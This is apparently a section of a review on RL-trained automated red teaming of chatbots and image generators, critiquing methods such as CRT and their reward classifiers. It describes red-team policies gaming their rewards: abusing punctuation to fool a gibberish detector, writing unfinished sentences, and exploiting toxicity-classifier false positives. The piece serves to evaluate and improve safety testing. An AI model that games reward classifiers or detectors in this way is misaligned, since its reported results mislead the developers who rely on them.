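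However, EIPO's constraint is a poor fit for red teaming, because a tester wants variety for its own sake. In the teapot example, dividing the prompts evenly among all five faults breaks the constraint, because it averages 0.908 and writing only about mirrors averages 0.95. Strictly enforced, EIPO would allow variety only among prompts that tie for the highest score, which would bring back the collapse that the bonuses were meant to prevent. Zhao and colleagues avoid this problem in DiveR-CT by using a threshold. An even division would meet a threshold of 0.9.

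Sharing data between the two policies could cause another problem. Chen and colleagues assume that the policies behave similarly, but in red teaming one would tend to collapse while the other should keep trying new prompts. The more their behavior differs, the less each can learn from the other's data.

None of the experiments described here trains a red-team policy with EIPO, and Zheng and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include it among its five methods. A useful first test would replace the strict constraint with a requirement to reach, for example, 90% of the second policy's average score. In the teapot example, the requirement would be 0.855, which is low enough to allow all five faults.

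## What the trained policies write: fluency and classifier errors

A test prompt is most useful if a person might plausibly type it and the output it produces is unsafe. Training can only approximate these two conditions. In CRT's instruction-following experiments, one classifier estimated whether each prompt was readable, another estimated whether the reply was toxic, and the policy was rewarded for satisfying both. Both classifiers make mistakes, so a policy can also be rewarded for prompts or replies that they misclassify.

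### The gibberish penalty

Hong and colleagues wanted these prompts to read like instructions from a person, and the KL penalty is too weak at their setting to ensure that. They therefore added a gibberish penalty to the objectives of both plain RL and CRT:

$$G(x)=-P(x\text{ is gibberish}).$$

The gibberish term has the same weight as the classifier score. The probability comes from a public text classifier, Hugging Face's *autonlp Gibberish Detector 492513457*, whose developer claims an accuracy of 97.36%. The detector distinguishes clean text from noise (random letters), word salad (real words in no sensible order) and mild gibberish (text with grammatical errors).

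Hong and colleagues found the penalty easy to keep small. They say that every method reached −0.1 or better (they print "≤", but must mean "≥") and that most of the text was therefore not gibberish. If −0.1 is an average over a run of 40,000 prompts, up to 4,000 of them could be pure nonsense. The average is also a poor guide to the successful prompts when successes are rare. If a run had only 200 successes and all of them were nonsense, they would lower the average by 0.005.

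CRT's novelty bonuses can offset the gibberish penalty. Under plain RL, a prompt that is certainly gibberish loses 1, the most it could gain from the classifier score, so it can at best match a readable but harmless prompt. Suppose that under CRT an ordinary prompt has a SelfBLEU score of 0.9 and an average similarity of 0.3 to the pool, while a nonsense prompt has 0.1 on both. The novelty bonuses subtract these scores, so the ordinary prompt loses 1.2 and the nonsense prompt loses 0.2. The gibberish penalty takes another 1 from the nonsense prompt, which makes the two level. If the detector gives the nonsense prompt only a 0.5 probability of being gibberish, that prompt is 0.5 ahead.

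### Rambling and unfinished prompts

Hong and colleagues print 14 different prompts that drew supposedly toxic replies from Llama-2-7b-chat. Ten are short questions or requests, some odd. The other four ramble through loosely connected clauses for more than 40 words, then break off, and one ends by repeating the same three words over and over. These four far exceed the 20-token limit in the listed settings, so this run evidently allowed longer prompts.

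Against Dolly-v2-7B, the CRT policy sometimes wrote incomplete sentences, as in five of the nine examples in the paper. At roughly ten words each, these five look too short for the 20-token limit to have cut them off. Hong and colleagues explain that Dolly, though trained to follow instructions, tends to continue the text it is given instead. It therefore responds to an unfinished sentence on a sensitive subject by writing the rest.

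This is a real fault in the target that its developer might want to know about. But people seldom send a chatbot half a sentence, and prompts that work this way all depend on the same fault, even when their subjects differ. The gibberish detector is unlikely to catch these prompts, because half a sentence can be good English up to the point where it stops.

### Punctuation as a source of diversity

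Wang and colleagues used the same detector, also at a weight of 1, to keep their image prompts readable. After long training, their policy raised the diversity of its prompts by abusing punctuation, which the detector was poor at recognising.

This would increase the reward through the SelfBLEU bonus. "A copper teapot in a mirror" contains five two-word sequences. Putting a different punctuation mark between each pair of words breaks up all five if the scoring software treats marks as separate tokens. The image generator would probably still draw a copper teapot in a mirror, so the prompt would keep its classifier score and gain novelty.

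The SelfBLEU bonus rewards any unfamiliar sequence, so the gibberish penalty has to rule out nonsense. The gibberish detector missed this kind of nonsense, so the policy could earn the bonus without the penalty. Its high accuracy gives little protection because training concentrates the policy's output on text the detector still misclassifies.

Wang and colleagues closed the gap with a second penalty. A prompt loses 1 if it breaks any of three rules:

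- It may contain only letters, digits, spaces and standard English punctuation.
- It may not have two or more punctuation marks in a row, whether they are the same or different.
- It must contain at least one word, and punctuation marks other than commas may not exceed 30% of the number of words.

They say this prevents the abuse, but they don't compare measurements with and without the rules. They also acknowledge that simple rules can't capture every use of punctuation. Read literally, the rules allow a comma after every word and penalise a correct sentence that ends with a full stop inside quotation marks.

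The rules work best if they are in place before the habit of breaking them has spread to the whole group. If all eight prompts in a GRPO group break a rule, they all lose 1 and the deduction cancels out.

Several of the finished policy's printed prompts are punctuated normally but are still hard to follow, because the parts of their descriptions don't fit together.

Another measure of fluency is perplexity, which is based on how well a language model predicts each token of a text:

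$$\mathrm{PPL}(x)=\exp\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_{<t})\right).$$

A perplexity of 20 means that a language model gave the actual tokens a typical probability of one in 20. *AutoPrompt* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used perplexity to compare prompts for image generators. It reported an average of 167 for its own method, which does not use RL, and between 2,776 and 11,646 for three earlier methods. Stray punctuation would probably raise perplexity, because a language model gives it a low probability. Perplexity is worse at detecting repetition, because a phrase that has already occurred five times is easy to predict. Some of the examples in *AutoPrompt* also break off in mid-sentence despite their low perplexity.

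### The "toxic" replies from Llama 2

Errors in the main reward matter more than clumsy prompts, because they can turn a harmless output into a reported failure. Hong and colleagues present CRT's 196 successful prompts for Llama-2-7b-chat as evidence that training on human preferences had not made the chatbot safe. Here they used a classifier trained on ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of implicit hate speech, because the developers of Llama 2 had used it in their evaluation.

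The printed examples don't support the claim well. In 13 of the 14 replies, the chatbot politely objects to the question, usually because it makes no sense. In the other, it retells a rambling prompt. The reply with the highest score, 98.7%, was that cats are not sentient and can't be friends with people. None of the replies contains an insult, a threat or a slur, though many are wrong or silly, and one is demeaning if taken literally, since it denies that a Chinese cook has a personal life.

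The set-up encouraged such replies, because Hong and colleagues gave the chatbot a standing instruction to explain the problem whenever a question made no sense. A policy that writes strange questions will therefore get many of these explanations. In them, the chatbot often states that some person or animal can't do something, and many demeaning statements about groups of people have a similar form. This may be why the classifier gave the explanations high scores, although Hong and colleagues don't investigate it.

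Hong and colleagues selected these examples, and the other 182 prompts may have drawn worse replies. They seem unlikely to have withheld offensive replies, because their examples from Dolly are explicit. A low classifier error rate would also be enough to produce the whole result. If the run had 40,000 prompts, like those against GPT2-alpaca and Dolly-v2-7B, a classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 200 would report about 200 toxic replies from a chatbot that never produced any. This is consistent with Lee and colleagues' finding, using a different classifier, that CRT had no success against the same chatbot.

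The same doubt applies to a small comparison with human testers. Hong and colleagues had 16 people, themselves and coworkers, spend five minutes each trying to draw toxic replies from the chatbot. None of their 100 attempts scored above 0.5, which the researchers take as a sign that automatic red teaming is strong. But the policy succeeded with only 196 of 40,000 prompts, or about 0.5%. At that rate, 100 attempts would all fail about 61% of the time, so the result doesn't show that people were any worse than the policy. People trying to provoke real abuse also have little reason to ask the muddled questions that lead to false positives.

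### How accurate was CRT's reward classifier?

A policy could overfit to its reward classifier, so Hong and colleagues checked for this on Dolly's replies. The reward classifier's scores correlated at 0.95 with those of another toxicity classifier and at 0.92 with those of the ToxiGen classifier. This is good evidence that the policy was not just exploiting quirks of the reward classifier.

They also had GPT-4 label 3,000 replies from each red-teaming method as toxic or not. A table compares GPT-4's labels (rows) with the reward classifier's (columns), using a cut-off of 0.5 for the classifier.

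| | Reward classifier: not toxic | Reward classifier: toxic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4: not toxic | 52.0% | 20.9% |
| GPT-4: toxic | 3.6% | 23.6% |

Precision is the share of the classifier's positive results that are correct. The classifier called $20.9+23.6=44.5\%$ of the replies toxic and GPT-4 agreed about 23.6%, so its precision for toxic replies was

$$\frac{23.6}{44.5}\approx0.53.$$

The paper instead gives a precision of 0.71 and a recall of 0.94, recall being the share of the true cases that the classifier finds. These figures match the non-toxic replies, since $52.0/72.9\approx0.71$ and $52.0/55.6\approx0.94$, but only if the rows belong to the reward classifier and the columns to GPT-4. The table labels them the other way round, so the paper must have swapped either the axis labels or the names of the two figures. If the axis labels are correct, nearly half of the reported successes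 were false alarms. If they are swapped, the precision for toxic replies was $23.6/27.2$, or about 0.87, and the recall was 0.53, so about one success in eight was a false alarm and the classifier missed nearly half of the toxic replies.

GPT-4's instructions defined toxicity broadly, as anything impolite, scary or likely to make anyone uncomfortable. If the labels are right, GPT-4 still found nothing toxic in about 47% of the replies the reward classifier had flagged.

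The correlation between the two sets of yes-or-no labels is about 0.52, whichever way round the axes are. This is far below the correlations of 0.95 and 0.92 with the other classifiers. Part of the gap comes from reducing scores to yes or no. The rest suggests that the toxicity classifiers share errors that GPT-4 doesn't make. If so, their agreement with one another is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

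Classifiers can also make many errors despite a high correlation between their scores. If half of 40,000 replies were clearly toxic and half clearly harmless, two classifiers could disagree completely about 1,000 of them and still have a correlation of 0.95. The check does not cover Llama 2, whose polite explanations are quite unlike Dolly's replies.

### Novelty and new classifier errors

A novelty bonus rewards new classifier errors as well as new failures. In the two-spouted teapot example, suppose the classifier also reports a second spout when a teapot has an elephant painted on it or a ladle lying behind it. Once the policy has written many prompts about mirrors, they might score 0.95 but have an average similarity of 0.4 to the pool, for a total reward of 0.55. A prompt for an elephant teapot that scores 0.8 and has a similarity of 0.2 would earn 0.6, so the classifier error would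 earn more than the real fault.

The share of classifier errors may grow as the search goes on. Suppose the target model has five real faults and the classifier has 20 such quirks. A policy that spread its prompts evenly over all 25 would report a varied set of failures, 80% of them false. If the developer then repaired the five faults, every remaining failure would be a classifier error. False alarms are therefore most likely to make up the majority of reported failures when the target is already fairly safe, as Llama-2-7b-chat was.

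A diversity score makes classifier errors harder to notice because each new kind of error looks like wider coverage. Restricting the score to successful prompts doesn't remove the errors, because the same classifier determines which prompts count as successful.

The novelty bonus can also reduce the damage from classifier errors. Plain RL may find one error and repeat it for the rest of the run, which makes its results almost worthless. The bonus pushes the policy away from any prompt it has overused, including one whose success is false, and some of its other successes may be real. It is unclear which effect is larger. Hong and colleagues pooled the replies from all their methods in the comparison with GPT-4, so we can't tell from their table whether CRT's successes were false more often than those of plain RL. Separate tables for the two methods would answer this for Dolly.

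One remedy is a better classifier. MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, CSAIL, reports that Hong and colleagues want to try using a large language model as the toxicity classifier, which a company could train on its own policy document. Such a model would probably recognise a polite refusal. But the prompt generator would then be rewarded for exploiting the new classifier's errors, so a person or system that had no part in the reward would still need to check the final results.

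### Averaging image classifiers

Wang and colleagues averaged the scores of their image classifiers partly to prevent this problem. They used three classifiers for nudity. NudeNet detects exposed body parts and returns its highest confidence, MHSC returns a probability for each category of harm, and LlavaGuard returns a verdict scored as 0 or 1. For violence and hate, they used only MHSC and LlavaGuard. With three classifiers, an error by one can raise the average by at most 1/3, so the policy gets a much higher reward for an image that all three classify as unsafe.

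With two classifiers the protection is weaker. Let $L$ be LlavaGuard's verdict and $M$ the MHSC probability. Wang and colleagues count a picture as unsafe if

$$\frac{L+M}{2}>0.5.$$

The average can't exceed 0.5 if $L=0$, however high $M$ is, but if $L=1$, any $M$ above zero is enough to exceed it. The success rates for violence and hate at this cut-off therefore depend almost entirely on LlavaGuard, although the average still matters as a reward.

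The two classifiers must have disagreed about most of the pictures that Wang and colleagues' full method produced for hate on Stable Diffusion 2.1. At least 84.6% of these pictures passed the cut-off, so LlavaGuard flagged at least that many. But the mean score was only 0.542, so the averages of $L$ and $M$ add up to 1.084, and the average of $M$ was at most 0.24. Either LlavaGuard flagged many harmless pictures or MHSC missed many hateful ones, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

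Using the lowest classifier score instead of the average would stop rewarding the policy for fooling just one classifier, but it would also miss real failures that one of the classifiers can't recognise.

People could settle such disagreements by looking at the images, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Hong and colleagues describe a human review of theirs. Kharlapenko and colleagues and Ma and colleagues did review images and found many false alarms, but those results, described earlier, come from other search methods or from generators that the CRT policy had not trained against.

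Reviewers could estimate a policy's precision to within about seven percentage points by checking only 200 pictures chosen at random from its reported successes. Detecting a ten-point difference in precision between CRT and plain RL would take about 400 pictures from each. For a varied policy, reviewers could group the pictures first and check a few from every group to cover the rare kinds too.
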